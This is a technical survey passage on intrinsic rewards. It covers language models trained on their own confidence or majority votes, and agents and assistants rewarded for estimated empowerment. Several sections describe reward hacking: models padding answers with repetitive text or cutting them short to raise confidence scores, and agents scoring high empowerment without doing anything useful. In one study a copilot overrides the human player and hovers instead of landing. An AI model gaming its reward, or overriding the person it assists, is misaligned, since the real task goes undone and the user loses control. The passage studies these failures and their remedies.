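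The same weights produce both the language model's answer and the score for it, whereas a discriminator or an empowerment critic is a separate network. Some methods compute the score from a snapshot of the policy taken just before each batch. Training therefore changes the scoring along with the behaviour, and there is no expert recording or known code to correct scoring errors.

### Measures of confidence

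A language model writes an answer of T tokens one token at a time. At position t, it gives probabilities pₜ to all the tokens in its vocabulary V and writes one of them, yₜ. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares five rewards for such an answer.

| Reward | Formula |
|---|---|
| Self-certainty | (1/T) Σ KL(U ‖ pₜ) |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H(pₜ) |
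| Trajectory entropy | (1/T) Σ ln pₜ(yₜ) |
| Sequence probability | p₁(y₁) × p₂(y₂) × … × p_T(y_T) |
| Majority vote | 1 if the final answer is the most common one among N samples, otherwise 0 |

U is the uniform distribution, which gives every token the same probability. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduced self-certainty as a model's only training reward. For a single position it is

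KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/|V|) Σ ln(|V| p(v))

With a vocabulary of four tokens, self-certainty is zero if each token has a probability of 0.25. It is 2.08 nats if one token has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, and 3.80 nats if the others fall to 0.001 each. The model was already almost sure of its choice at 0.97, so the score can keep growing long after the choice has stopped changing.

The policy usually samples a group of answers to each problem, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely, even when they are wrong.

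He and colleagues show what this does in the case of majority voting. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and let β set the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current policy. The policy that maximises the reward minus this penalty gives the same answer with probability

p′ = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

With β = 1, a probability of 40% rises to 64%, then 83%, then 93%. Real training steps raise the probability by less, but they do so whether or not the answer is right. He and colleagues prove that if the majority answer never changes, the policy ends up giving it every time. They extend the analysis to the other rewards and conclude that all of them sharpen the model's initial preferences.

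### Slow decline, short answers and repetition

To test this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems, with 32 answers per problem. When majority voting supplied the reward, accuracy at first matched or exceeded that of a model trained with the answer key. It then fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

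The researchers tuned each of the five rewards separately, varying the randomness of sampling, the batch size, the number of samples and the penalty for drift. Nearly all the settings eventually led to a decline. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

The rewards failed in different ways. Self-certainty and majority voting declined slowest and did not collapse within the first pass. Sequence probability led to very short answers. Both entropy rewards led to long, repetitive text.

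A calculation shows why the last two patterns occur. Suppose a model can give a bare answer of 5 tokens, each with probability 0.5, or a worked solution of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.9. It can also pad the solution with 900 repeated tokens, each with probability 0.99. To compute the entropy, suppose a single other token has all the remaining probability at each position.

| Answer | Sequence probability | Average ln p | Average entropy |
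|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 0.031 | −0.693 | 0.693 |
| Worked solution | 0.000027 | −0.105 | 0.325 |
| Padded solution | 0.000000003 | −0.020 | 0.083 |

Every extra token multiplies the sequence probability by a number below 1, so the bare answer scores more than a thousand times as high as the worked solution, even though the model is much less sure of each token in the bare answer. Averaging over tokens removes this length penalty, but the padded answer then scores highest under both entropy rewards because its predictable tokens dilute the uncertain ones. Yang and colleagues define the entropy rewards as sums instead of averages, and a sum of logarithms favours shorter answers just as the product does.

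Self-certainty can also fail badly, despite its slow decline in these experiments. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for self-certainty on a different set of mathematics problems. Between training steps 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54 while accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. In one late answer, a model repeatedly listed and checked the divisors of 284 but left out 142, even though it had already computed 284/2 = 142. Its self-certainty on this problem was higher than when the model was most accurate.

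### Programming problems

Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. They left out sequence probability and majority voting, the latter because two correct programs can look different. They added probability disparity, the average gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The table gives accuracy on LiveCodeBench v5, a test set of programming problems, after training with 16 samples per problem and a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer.

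| Reward | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 15.2% (step 50) | 9.3% (step 200) | about 600 |
| Token entropy | 16.6% (step 30) | 13.9% (step 160) | about 8,100 |
| Trajectory entropy | 15.1% (step 50) | 13.9% (step 170) | about 8,000 |
| Probability disparity | 15.0% (step 40) | 13.3% (step 150) | about 8,180 |

A model rewarded for passing tests reached 15.4% at step 100 with answers of about 5,300 tokens. The final lengths in the table come from the paper's appendix and are hard to reconcile with its main text, where answers under all four confidence rewards had shrunk to 731–1,049 tokens by step 100. According to the appendix, the entropy and disparity rewards led to short answers when the model sampled 8 or 12 answers per problem.

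Whether a model becomes brief or repetitive therefore doesn't depend on the formula alone. All four rewards are averages, so a model can raise them either by adding confident text to outweigh its uncertain reasoning steps or by leaving those steps out. In the worked example, a bare answer whose tokens each had a probability of 0.99 would score higher than even the padded solution.

Self-certainty rose faster with 16 samples per problem than with 8 or 12. This is likely because a larger group makes it possible to estimate more accurately which changes raise confidence, so training optimizes the wrong target more efficiently. Training with the reward for passing tests remained stable for all three group sizes.

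Jin and colleagues also tried a penalty on the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model. With it, self-certainty rose more slowly, and accuracy peaked at 15.0% and then fell to 13.0% by step 80. The 9.3% accuracy without the penalty was measured at step 200, so comparing the two final figures probably exaggerates the benefit. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty also slowed the rise in confidence but did not improve final accuracy much.

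Training on confidence also weakened the link between confidence and correctness, which the method depends on. After 105 steps of training on self-certainty, the model's confidence had risen for both right and wrong programs, and it distinguished between them less well than the confidence of the model trained on test results. Switching to test results at step 50 gave 15.1% after 40 more steps, about the same as using them from the start, while switching at step 105 gave only 12.0%.

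### When confidence is a good guide

Yang and colleagues name two conditions for success. The starting model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the given problems. The second condition often holds at first. Xing, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding the Journey, Not Just the Destination*, found that the gap between the two most likely tokens was larger and steadier in correct answers than in wrong ones. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) found that confidence in the last few tokens of an answer correlated best with accuracy.

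That paper also reports gains from the token-entropy reward across several model families and five test sets. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow the instructions, so part of the improvement may have been in formatting rather than reasoning. Jin and colleagues used random rewards as a control. When trained with longer answers, their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% on LiveCodeBench v5 with random rewards, 14.5% with the best confidence reward, and 18.5% with rewards based on test results.

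Jin and colleagues got much better results with Qwen3-4B. Training on self-certainty reached 41.5% on the same test set, compared with 34.6% for training on test results, and the advantage lasted until the end of the run at step 105. On a newer version of the test set the two were almost equal, at 26.3% and 26.5%. They suggest that confidence works better in models with enough capacity, but size can't be the whole explanation, because training on test results clearly worked better in their 7-billion-parameter model.

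Collapse also depends on the number of training problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, training with majority voting remained stable for 600 steps on 128 problems or fewer but collapsed on 512 or more. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. Consistent with this, the policy drifted less from its starting point when trained on fewer problems. Another possible reason is that the sampled answers to each problem soon all agree. If training compares rewards within a group of samples, identical rewards provide no learning signal.

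Small sets remained safe even when the majority votes were wrong. He and colleagues picked 32 problems on which nearly all the initial majority answers were incorrect. After 100 training steps, the majority answers to all 32 were wrong, yet accuracy improved on two separate test sets. The model can't have gained this accuracy by learning correct answers to the training problems. It may have become more decisive on other problems, where its preferred answer was right.

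Training on single problems supports this explanation. When He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with the trajectory-entropy reward, its most likely answer changed between right and wrong on only three. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident in the answer that was already most likely.

How long a model trains before it collapses can therefore indicate how well its confidence matches correctness. Across seven models, He and colleagues found that those that took longer to collapse under majority-vote training also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key.

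### The two gaps

The system computes self-certainty, entropy and sequence probability exactly from the policy's own output. If the target is the model's confidence, these rewards have no estimation gap, only an objective gap, because the designers wanted correct answers. These methods don't train confidence to match correctness and have no answer key for doing so, which is a reason not to treat confidence as an estimate of correctness and overconfidence as an estimation error, though one could instead define them that way.

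Majority voting has both gaps. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) separates two sources of error. The majority answer in a sample can differ from the model's most likely answer, and the most likely answer can itself be wrong. Drawing more samples reduces only the first error, which is the estimation gap.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time. A majority vote among 15 samples is right about 21% of the time, and a vote among 101 samples about 2% of the time. The larger vote better estimates which answer the model prefers, but it makes the reward worse because the model prefers the wrong answer. If the model were right 60% of the time, the same votes would be right about 79% and 98% of the time.

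During training, an estimation gap can turn into an objective gap. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, trained three models by majority vote on multiple-choice questions. When two answers start out close, chance differences in the first few votes can decide which wins. Each vote makes its winner more likely in the next, so an unlucky sample can make a wrong answer the model's most probable one. They counted a question as decided once one answer reached a probability of 95%. In the sets they trained for 300 steps, no other answer later overtook the winner on any of the 1,792 decided questions.

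Such errors are easy to miss in the reward's average accuracy. If four of ten samples agree on a wrong answer and the other six give six different wrong answers, the reward is correct for six of the ten samples, but the only answer it reinforces is wrong. *TRUER* (2026) checked the rewards during majority-vote training on a set of mathematics problems and found that 82% of the reward errors in the last part of training were rewards for wrong answers.

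### Remedies

Wang, Wang and their co-authors make training more cautious on problems where the vote is split. Their method matched or beat the best competing method in 24 of 30 comparisons, but it can't detect a wrong answer that the samples agree on.

Lu and colleagues kept self-certainty as the basis of the reward but made it harder for an answer to earn a reward through a few very confident passages. They rank each answer's tokens by certainty and compute the average certainty in ten windows, from the most certain tokens to the least. An answer beats another if its average is higher in at least eight windows, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it beats at least three quarters of the other answers. Answers below a minimum length are excluded from the comparison, which also prevents the model from earning rewards with very short answers.

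When Qwen3-1.7B was trained with this method, its accuracy on the training problems fell from 75.2% midway through training to 71.1% at the end, compared with a fall from 68.6% to 24.6% with plain self-certainty. Across 12 test sets, the final version averaged 45.3%, compared with 39.2% for the starting model and 43.8% for a model trained with the answer key. The method also beat training with the answer key on one of the two other models. The gains lasted to the end of these runs, but Lu and colleagues tested only small models and a fairly small set of training problems.

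He and colleagues asked the model to check its own answers instead of measuring its confidence. They used Countdown, a task in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Finding a suitable expression is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. Around step 200, the model's judgements became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them, but they then recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking instructions, while the instruction-tuned version succeeded with both.

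## Agents trained on a learned estimate of their own empowerment

Empowerment is the maximum information that an agent's actions can transmit to its future state. It has a definite value at every state, but nobody can compute that value exactly in a large world. An agent that seeks out states with high empowerment therefore needs a network to estimate it, and the agent's reward is whatever the network outputs.

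Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 estimator uses a decoder to infer the sequence of actions taken between a starting state and a final state. The more reliably the decoder can reconstruct the actions, the more information they carried. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced LatentGCE, which instead predicts outcomes from actions. As Ji and colleagues explain in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, LatentGCE converts states and actions into learned lists of numbers, in which the outcome is a linear function of the actions plus bell-curve noise. A formula then gives the empowerment directly, without a search for the best actions.

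Belikov discusses the simplest relation of this kind, S′ = A + noise. If the actions have a standard deviation of σ and the noise has a standard deviation of N, the action and the outcome share

I(A; S′) = ½ log₂(1 + σ²/N²)

bits. Suppose that A is the position, in metres, where a robot puts down a cup, and that σ is 1. With noise of 0.1 the robot has 3.3 bits of control, enough to distinguish about 10 positions. With noise of 0.001 it has about 10 bits, or 1,000 positions. The cup can't go anywhere it couldn't go before, and few people care about a difference of a few millimetres. Each further halving of the noise adds another bit, without limit. The formula is exact, so this is purely an objective gap.

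Belikov points out that an agent can also raise its empowerment estimate by using larger actions, so designers have to limit how large actions can be. Adding noise to the agent's observations or actions keeps the estimate finite.

### Skills as probes of control

Ji and colleagues estimate the control available at a state by trying out skills from it. An agent has a lot of control where it can carry out many skills with clearly different results. Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment, trains a skill policy, which carries out the skills, and a navigation policy, which looks for good places to start them. Training repeats five steps:

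1. The navigation policy acts for 100 steps, and the system records the state it has reached.
2. The system draws a random code z, and the skill policy acts on it for the rest of the episode. This takes 300 steps in the robot tasks and 900 in a video game.
3. A classifier trains to recognise the code from an earlier state and a later one.
4. The skill policy trains with the classifier's score as its reward, while a skill critic learns to predict the score that each skill will collect.
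5. For each state the navigation policy visits, the system draws eight codes and averages the skill critic's predictions for them. This average is the navigation policy's reward.

The classifier has the same form as in the distance-based skill methods. In the space learned by the network φ, its score depends on how far the later state s₊ lies from the skill's starting state s₀ in the direction of the code:

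f(s₀, s₊, z) = (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀))ᵀz / 0.1

The skill policy's full reward for reaching a state s′ is

r = f(s₀, s′, z) − λ log E[exp f(s₀, s′, z′)]

where the average is over random codes z′. At λ = 1 this is the usual lower bound on information, but Zheng and colleagues had found that the second term discourages exploration. Ji and colleagues therefore set λ to 0 for the first 30% of training, raise it steadily to 1 over the next 50%, and leave it there. The reward starts as a signal that encourages movement and ends as an estimate of empowerment.

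The skills start where the navigation policy stops, so the agent tests the states that the skill critic rates highly, and the critic can correct its overestimates. In one comparison, Ji and colleagues removed this handover and trained both policies from the episode's initial state. The agent still learned meaningful skills from that state, but the navigation policy no longer consistently found good places. This fits the explanation, although they did not measure how much the critic overrated untested states.

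The correction is also imperfect. In the robot tasks, the system gets more training examples from each episode by relabeling old experience with other starting states and with whichever code appears to fit best. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the estimates and makes some skills collapse into one another.

### What the agents learned to do

The video game was Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights monsters. The game has 22 achievements, but the new agents were never rewarded for them. The agents reached 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The best earlier agent without task rewards, trained by Mohamed and colleagues to seek futures that are hard to identify, reached about 5.5.

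The navigation policy learned to collect wood and saplings and to build a crafting table. From there, different skills led the agent to mine stone, make a pickaxe or plant a tree. Some agents walled themselves in with plants and tables when enemies came near. They also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons, which makes sense because an agent loses all control over its environment when it dies. An agent rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to make things.

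The comparison with the earlier agent is less even than it appears from the two scores. Both agents trained for about a billion steps, but the new method also ran extra skills from copied game states to train its classifier, which added 0.9 simulator steps for every step in the official count. After a billion steps, λ had also reached only 0.4, so the reward still favoured exploration more than a true estimate of empowerment would.

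The other tasks used simulated robots. In one, a four-legged ant shared a walled arena with a ball. When all 42 measurements of the ant and the ball counted towards empowerment, the ant walked to the middle of the arena and used its skills to head in different directions from there. When only the ball's position counted, the ant went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. In a third task, a robot gripper moved behind three blocks and stayed there until it used a skill to knock them in one direction or another.

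Ji and colleagues ran the two older estimators on the same three tasks. Agents trained with Mohamed and Rezende's method were unstable and barely moved in the arena. LatentGCE's agents stood still when control over everything counted. When only control over the ball counted, they sometimes kicked it into a corner, where the ant has less control over it. Neither method has complete public code, so Ji and colleagues wrote their own versions, and the originals might have done better. On two very simple tasks, a pendulum and a ball in a box, their version of LatentGCE found the states of highest empowerment, but their version of Mohamed and Rezende's method did not.

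### High scores without meaningful behaviour

Empowerment by definition depends on the agent's starting state, so the classifier should receive that state as input. In the arena with all 42 measurements, giving it the starting state made training fail. The classifier and the policies overfitted to small perturbations, and the estimated information was high even though the ant hardly went anywhere.

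Memorisation probably contributed. Forty-two precise measurements identify a starting state almost uniquely, so a classifier trained on one skill starting there can memorise which code goes with that state and ignore what the skill did. Its score on the training data then exceeds the true information, because the lower bound holds only for fresh samples.

For the robots, Ji and colleagues therefore trained the standard classifier on pairs of states from anywhere in an episode. This gives it more varied examples, but a state from the middle of a skill may already reveal the code. The classifier then estimates

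I(Z; S₀, S₊) = I(Z; S₀) + I(Z; S₊|S₀)

where S₀ is now the earlier state of the pair. Only I(Z; S₊|S₀) measures control from that state onwards. In the arena, the version that produced the best behaviour was therefore not, strictly speaking, an estimate of empowerment.

A more flexible classifier, which could compute any function of the two states instead of the difference φ(s₊) − φ(s₀), also made things worse. Training became less stable, and when only the ball counted, the agent moved it through 280 of the arena's 576 squares, compared with 539 for the standard version. The table compares the main variants.

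| Version | Task | Estimated empowerment | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier given the true starting state | Ant, everything counts | High | Barely moves |
| More flexible classifier | Ant, everything counts | Higher than standard | Ends far from the centre |
| Standard schedule for λ | Crafter | Rises steadily | 7 to 8 achievements |
| λ = 1 throughout | Crafter | Much lower | Far fewer achievements |
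| λ = 0 throughout | Crafter | No longer a lower bound | More than 9 achievements |
| Classifier trained on any pair of states | Crafter | Collapses | Many achievements |

The estimates come from different formulas, so Ji and colleagues warn against comparing their sizes directly. Even so, the estimate predicts behaviour poorly. In Crafter, agents unlocked the most achievements with a reward that does not measure empowerment, and using the proper lower bound from the beginning gave one of the worst results.

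High scores in the arena could have come from an estimation gap, where the classifier memorised its examples and the information wasn't there. They could also have come from an objective gap, where the ant really did signal its code through tiny joint movements, but the information was useless. Scoring the classifier on new runs from the same starting states would distinguish the two, since the score would fall if the classifier had memorised its examples and stay high if the signals were real. The experiments do not include this test.

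Ji and colleagues used two methods to keep agents from being rewarded for trivial information. They added random noise to the states while training the robots' classifier, so the ant's skills had to differ by more than the noise to earn a reward. They also restricted which variables counted towards empowerment, because an agent can otherwise score highly by changing things that don't matter. In Crafter, only the player's inventory counted. If health had counted too, a skill that lowered the player's health would have earned reward for producing another distinguishable outcome. The restriction applied only to the classifier's input, so the policies still had access to the other variables.

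This remedy again relies on the designers' knowledge, as when they gave skill discriminators only an object's coordinates. An agent rewarded for control over a ball goes to the ball, but people decided that the ball was important. The inventory is an equally strong hint in a game where many achievements require collecting or making things.

Average estimated empowerment rose during training in every version tested on the robots, including those that behaved poorly, so that measure alone could not distinguish them from the versions that behaved well. Ji and colleagues therefore also measured the ant's distance from the centre or from the ball, the gripper's distance from the blocks, and the number of achievements in Crafter. None of these figures depends on the classifier, so the agent can't improve them by exploiting it. But they require the designers to know in advance what good behaviour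 looks like.

### An estimator without known values to match

Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, estimate empowerment from recordings alone, using 50 hypothetical skills that are never run. One network predicts where each skill would lead from a given state. It learns this from single recorded steps, by making its prediction for one state agree with its prediction for the next. A policy learns to make the skills' predicted futures as different as possible, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. The empowerment estimate is the amount of information the predicted futures carry about which skill led to them.

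No test compares this estimate with known values. Garg and colleagues explain that the true value is intractable to compute in continuous environments, so they judge the estimator by whether its maps look right. In a maze, the estimate peaked at the junctions and was low in the dead ends and at the entrances to teleporters, which send the agent to a random exit. In the arena, it peaked around the ball, and in recorded runs it dropped as soon as the ant kicked the ball away.

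These patterns are reassuring, but they don't show how large the estimation gap is, and some could be explained whether the estimate rose or fell. For example, the estimate fell when a robot arm lifted a block. Garg and colleagues attribute this to the gripper having to stay closed, which leaves the arm fewer choices. But a rise could have been explained by the arm being able to put the block in more places. A stricter test would be to compare the estimates with exact values in small grid worlds, as Mohamed and Rezende did with theirs in 2015.

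The maps revealed one clear error. When the penalty for straying from the recordings was too strong, the empowerment estimate was much too low right at the ball. In that dataset, an ant near the ball almost always dribbled it, so all 50 imagined skills dribbled it too and could not be told apart. The researchers noticed the error because they already knew that the ball should give the ant more control. In an unfamiliar environment, they might have mistaken the low estimate for a real feature of the environment.

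Without any noise, two skills whose paths never meet count as perfectly distinct, however close together they run, and the information reaches its ceiling of γ log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits with a discount factor of 0.99. Garg and colleagues therefore added a little noise to the actions, so that neighbouring paths overlap. But the estimate hardly changed when they varied this noise by a factor of 1,000, which they present as robustness. An accurate estimate should normally respond to such a change, since reducing the noise a hundredfold in the cup example added more than 6 bits. One possible explanation is that the network represents every future as a bell curve of fixed width, which may blur nearby paths far more than the noise does, but they did not test this.

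Four older estimators, adapted to work from recordings, did worse. One was near its ceiling almost everywhere, and two gave noisy or unusable maps. The fourth uses a formula that in theory is also a lower bound on information, but its estimates were "virtually unbounded". Such a formula can give values far above the true information when a network evaluates it on a limited number of samples.

Garg and colleagues then froze their estimator and used it to guide exploration in nine combinations of task and dataset. They based the bonus on the highest estimate reached anywhere in the episode, so the agent gained little by staying in a state with a high estimate. Rewarding the empowerment of each state might have led the agent to stay in the best one. Adding the bonus improved on the basic method in five of the nine cases and did about as well in the others, although the researchers tried three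 bonus sizes for each case and reported the best. They also reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training, which left a policy little time to exploit any state that the frozen estimator overrated.

### What exact empowerment is good for

In worlds small enough to calculate empowerment almost exactly, the positions with high empowerment are often ones people would consider good. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues calculated it for several grids. In an open room, the centre had the highest empowerment. In a grid where a key opened more areas, an agent that started without the key fetched it and then went to the centre. When a wall with a gap divided the room, the gap had the highest empowerment over long horizons, because the agent's choice of skill there most affects which side it can reach quickly.

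The paper's theorem for finite worlds puts a figure on what such control is worth to an agent that picks its best skill for a random reward. Each state's reward comes from a bell curve centred on zero. If no state is favoured, the variance of each reward equals the number of states. With the information I in nats, the expected return J of the best skill satisfies

J ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

so J is at least about half of I. The proof first compares the best skill with the average over all skills. The agent can choose any one skill when it beats that average, so J can't be small if some skill's return often differs from the average by a lot. Such differences are large when the skills spend their time in different states. The proof then shows that the skills can't carry much information unless they do.

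The theorem's lower bound on return can be very loose. If an agent can reliably reach either of two states, the bound is 0.34 and the actual return is 0.80. With 100 such states, the bound is 2.3 and the actual return is about 25.

Two reliable destinations can give an agent more empowerment than three less reliable ones, yet a lower expected return. Suppose each destination's reward is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An agent that can reach either of two destinations with certainty has 1 bit of empowerment and an expected return of 0.56 if it aims for the better one. An agent with three destinations that reaches the intended one 80% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time, has only 0.66 bits, but its expected return is 0.59 if it aims for the best one. An agent that seeks empowerment would choose the position with two destinations,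 even if its estimate of empowerment were perfect.

Empowerment can grow without limit in a continuous world while its usefulness vanishes. The proof uses K skills, each of which takes the agent in one step to its own destination and leaves it there. All the destinations lie within a distance ε of a single point. The agent's position at the random stopping time carries γ log₂ K bits of information about the skill, because the agent is still at the start with probability 1 − γ, and otherwise its position identifies the skill. For any reward that changes by at most 1 per metre, the returns of any two skills differ by at most 2γε.

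With a discount factor of 0.99 and 1,024 skills whose destinations are all within a millimetre of the point, the agent has 9.9 bits of empowerment, but its choice of skill changes the return by at most 0.002. With about a million such skills, it has 19.8 bits, and its choice still changes the return by at most 0.002.

The theorem's guarantee can also fail in a finite world if rewards depend on some differences between destinations more than others. If every destination always gives the same reward as every other, an agent can have any amount of information about where it will end up and gain nothing from it. The guarantee weakens in proportion as rewards vary less with the differences that affect them least, and here they don't vary with those differences at all.

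These results explain why the noise in the classifier's input helped the robots. Noise of a fixed size limits how many destinations the classifier can tell apart in a small space. However, somebody has to choose the size of the noise, as with the knee sensor.

### The alarm and the display

In the examples so far, empowerment rewards useless forms of control. It can also lead an agent to give up knowledge for the sake of control. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, describe a machine whose alarm may go off a single time, at a moment the agent can't foresee, or may stay silent forever. On its first move, the agent chooses between two permanent modes:

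- **Inspection** shows at once whether the alarm will ever ring, and then leaves the machine's display off.
- **Play** leaves the display on. Each time, the agent can choose one of two digits for it to show, along with a colour that the machine picks at random.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes and knows from the start exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from the display. Viteri and colleagues judge a mode by whether its records could substitute for those of the other. An agent that inspected could write a convincing record of play by generating digits and colours from the known rule and copying what the alarm did. But an agent that played can't reconstruct the inspection's answer, because no finite period of silence rules out a later alarm, and in the worst case it can do no better than toss a coin.

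Viteri and colleagues calculated which policy each kind of intrinsic reward favours. They used the exact rewards and the best possible policies, so the results don't depend on errors in networks or training. Rewards for surprise favour play at every discount factor, because the random colours never become predictable. This is the noisy television problem again, in the version where the agent has a remote control. A count-based bonus, which is larger for observations the agent has seen less often, also favours play in any run of at least 64 steps, because the dark display always looks the same.

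A reward for information gain, which rewards reductions in uncertainty about the world, favours inspection at every discount factor below 1. Without discounting and with unlimited time, it no longer does, because an agent that only listens eventually receives the same total of 2 bits. Such an agent becomes ever more confident that a silent alarm will stay silent, so its average uncertainty shrinks to zero.

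In a separate example, some rewards for learning fail. An agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. One of the rewards adds up how much the probability of each possible world changes at every step. The agent gets 1.875 for learning all four bits at once and 3 (1 per bit) for learning three in sequence, so it gets more reward for learning less. Information gain instead gives more for the full answer, 4 bits compared with 3 for the partial one.

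Exact empowerment is higher for playing than for inspecting. When the display is on, an agent that chooses both digits equally often produces four equally likely combinations of digit and colour, which have 2 bits of entropy. The agent doesn't control the colour, which accounts for 1 bit, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The machine alternates between the display and the alarm, which the agent can't influence, so the agent's empowerment averages half a bit per step for as long as it plays. After an inspection, the average is zero. Learning whether the alarm will ring adds no empowerment, because the agent can't affect the alarm.

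The agent prefers play at every discount factor and however many actions ahead empowerment is calculated, so a more accurate critic would only make it more certain to skip the inspection. Whether this is a fault depends on what the designers wanted. Keeping the display on is sensible for a machine meant to show digits. But an agent meant to explore has permanently given up the one answer it could not get any other way, to keep control of a display it already understood.

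## Assistants trained to empower a person

The agent with the display kept control for itself, but an assistant can be rewarded for the empowerment of a person it works with. Empowerment is then measured over the person's choices, and the assistant's behaviour is part of the person's environment. The assistant can change what those choices lead to, for example by unlocking a door, but it can't make them for the person.

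An assistant's estimate of a person's empowerment is harder to check than an agent's estimate of its own. The agent can run its skills from a state and see where they lead, but an assistant can't make a person try every option from every state, so it needs a model of how the person would act. The simplest model assumes that the person moves at random, and more elaborate ones learn from what the person has done before.

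The idea is appealing because the assistant can help without guessing what the person wants. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that controls four doors. The person is heading for door C, but a robot that tries to infer the person's goal mistakenly chooses B. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves the other two shut, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same place as C.

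### Random simulations as a measure of control

Du and colleagues add the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight c, to any other reward the assistant has. They first tested this in a grid where heavy blocks trap a simulated person and only the assistant can move the blocks. The assistant estimated empowerment by simulating 1,000 random trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states.

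When four blocks surrounded the person, this assistant freed the person to reach the goal in all 100 trials. An assistant that inferred the goal from two candidates also succeeded every time, and the person needed fewer steps (2.6 on average instead of 4.8). But its success rate fell to 55% when the true goal was missing from its list, and to 50% when every cell was a candidate. In the failures, it put a block on top of the goal. The person then waited beside the block, so the assistant got no further clue about the goal.

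Counting end states doesn't work when positions vary continuously, so for a harder task the researchers used the variance of the final positions in 10 random simulations. Variance is a rough substitute. Two places ten metres apart offer 1 bit of choice and have a variance of 25, while eleven places in a row, one metre apart, offer almost 3.5 bits but have a variance of only 10. Unlike empowerment, variance also rises when the surroundings are random.

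The harder task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a marked site. A copilot could override the player. It received data on the spacecraft and the player's last 20 inputs, but not on the site's location. Twenty people played 50 episodes with each of two copilots. They landed successfully 17% of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33% of the time with one that was also trained with the variance bonus. They agreed more strongly that the second copilot made parts of the task easier than that the first did. They also reported more control with the second copilot on average, but that difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions.

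The result depended on giving the bonus a small weight. When the weight was too large, the copilot tended to override the player and hover, sometimes preventing any landing. This behaviour seems to combine both gaps. The simulations apply random actions to the spacecraft without checking whether the player's commands still reach it, so a copilot that ignores the player keeps the full bonus. An exact measure of the player's control would fall to zero in that case, which makes this an estimation gap. But even an exact measure would discourage landing, because landing ends the game and, with it, the player's control.

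The copilot's policy trained against the estimate, which came from a fixed formula, so the copilot could exploit flaws in the formula but not errors in a learned network.

### Networks that estimate a person's control

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, used a learned estimate to train an interface that turns a person's commands into a machine's actions. They point out that control alone is a poor target. If someone scrambles the keys of a keyboard, each key still produces its own letter and carries as much information as before, but typing becomes much harder. They therefore measured the information between the command X and the whole change from state S to S′:

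I(X; (S, S′)) = I(X; S) + I(X; S′ | S)

The second term is the person's influence on the next state. The first term is high when a person's commands vary with the situation but the same situation reliably produces the same command. The researchers assume this happens when an interface is intuitive. The first term has its own objective gap, because a person who always presses whichever key the screen indicates scores as well on it as one who chooses freely.

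A network estimated a lower bound on this information. In 540,000 recorded examples of people using keyboards and eye-tracking interfaces, the estimate had an average rank correlation of 0.43 with task success. Twelve people then moved a cursor with a distorted mouse while the system adjusted the interface to raise the estimate. In under 30 minutes of training, the system found interfaces that let them reach their targets faster than a random interface did.

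The researchers optimised the interface against a learned estimate, with real people. But the interface was only a linear formula, and they scored each candidate on data from new episodes with the person, which they kept out of the network's training. The optimisation therefore had little opportunity to exploit the network's mistakes.

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, gave the assistant a full reinforcement learning policy. Its reward estimates effective empowerment, the information that the person's actual choices carry about a later state s₊. One network, φ, encodes the current state with the actions of both the person and the assistant. Another, φ′, leaves out the person's action, and a third, ψ, encodes the later state. The reward is

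r = [φ(s, a_R, a_H) − φ′(s, a_R)]ᵀ ψ(s₊)

where a_R is the assistant's action and a_H the person's. With perfectly trained networks, this equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much likelier the later state becomes once the person's action is known. If stepping left makes a person four times as likely to end up at a door, reaching the door after that step earns 2 bits. The networks train alongside the assistant.

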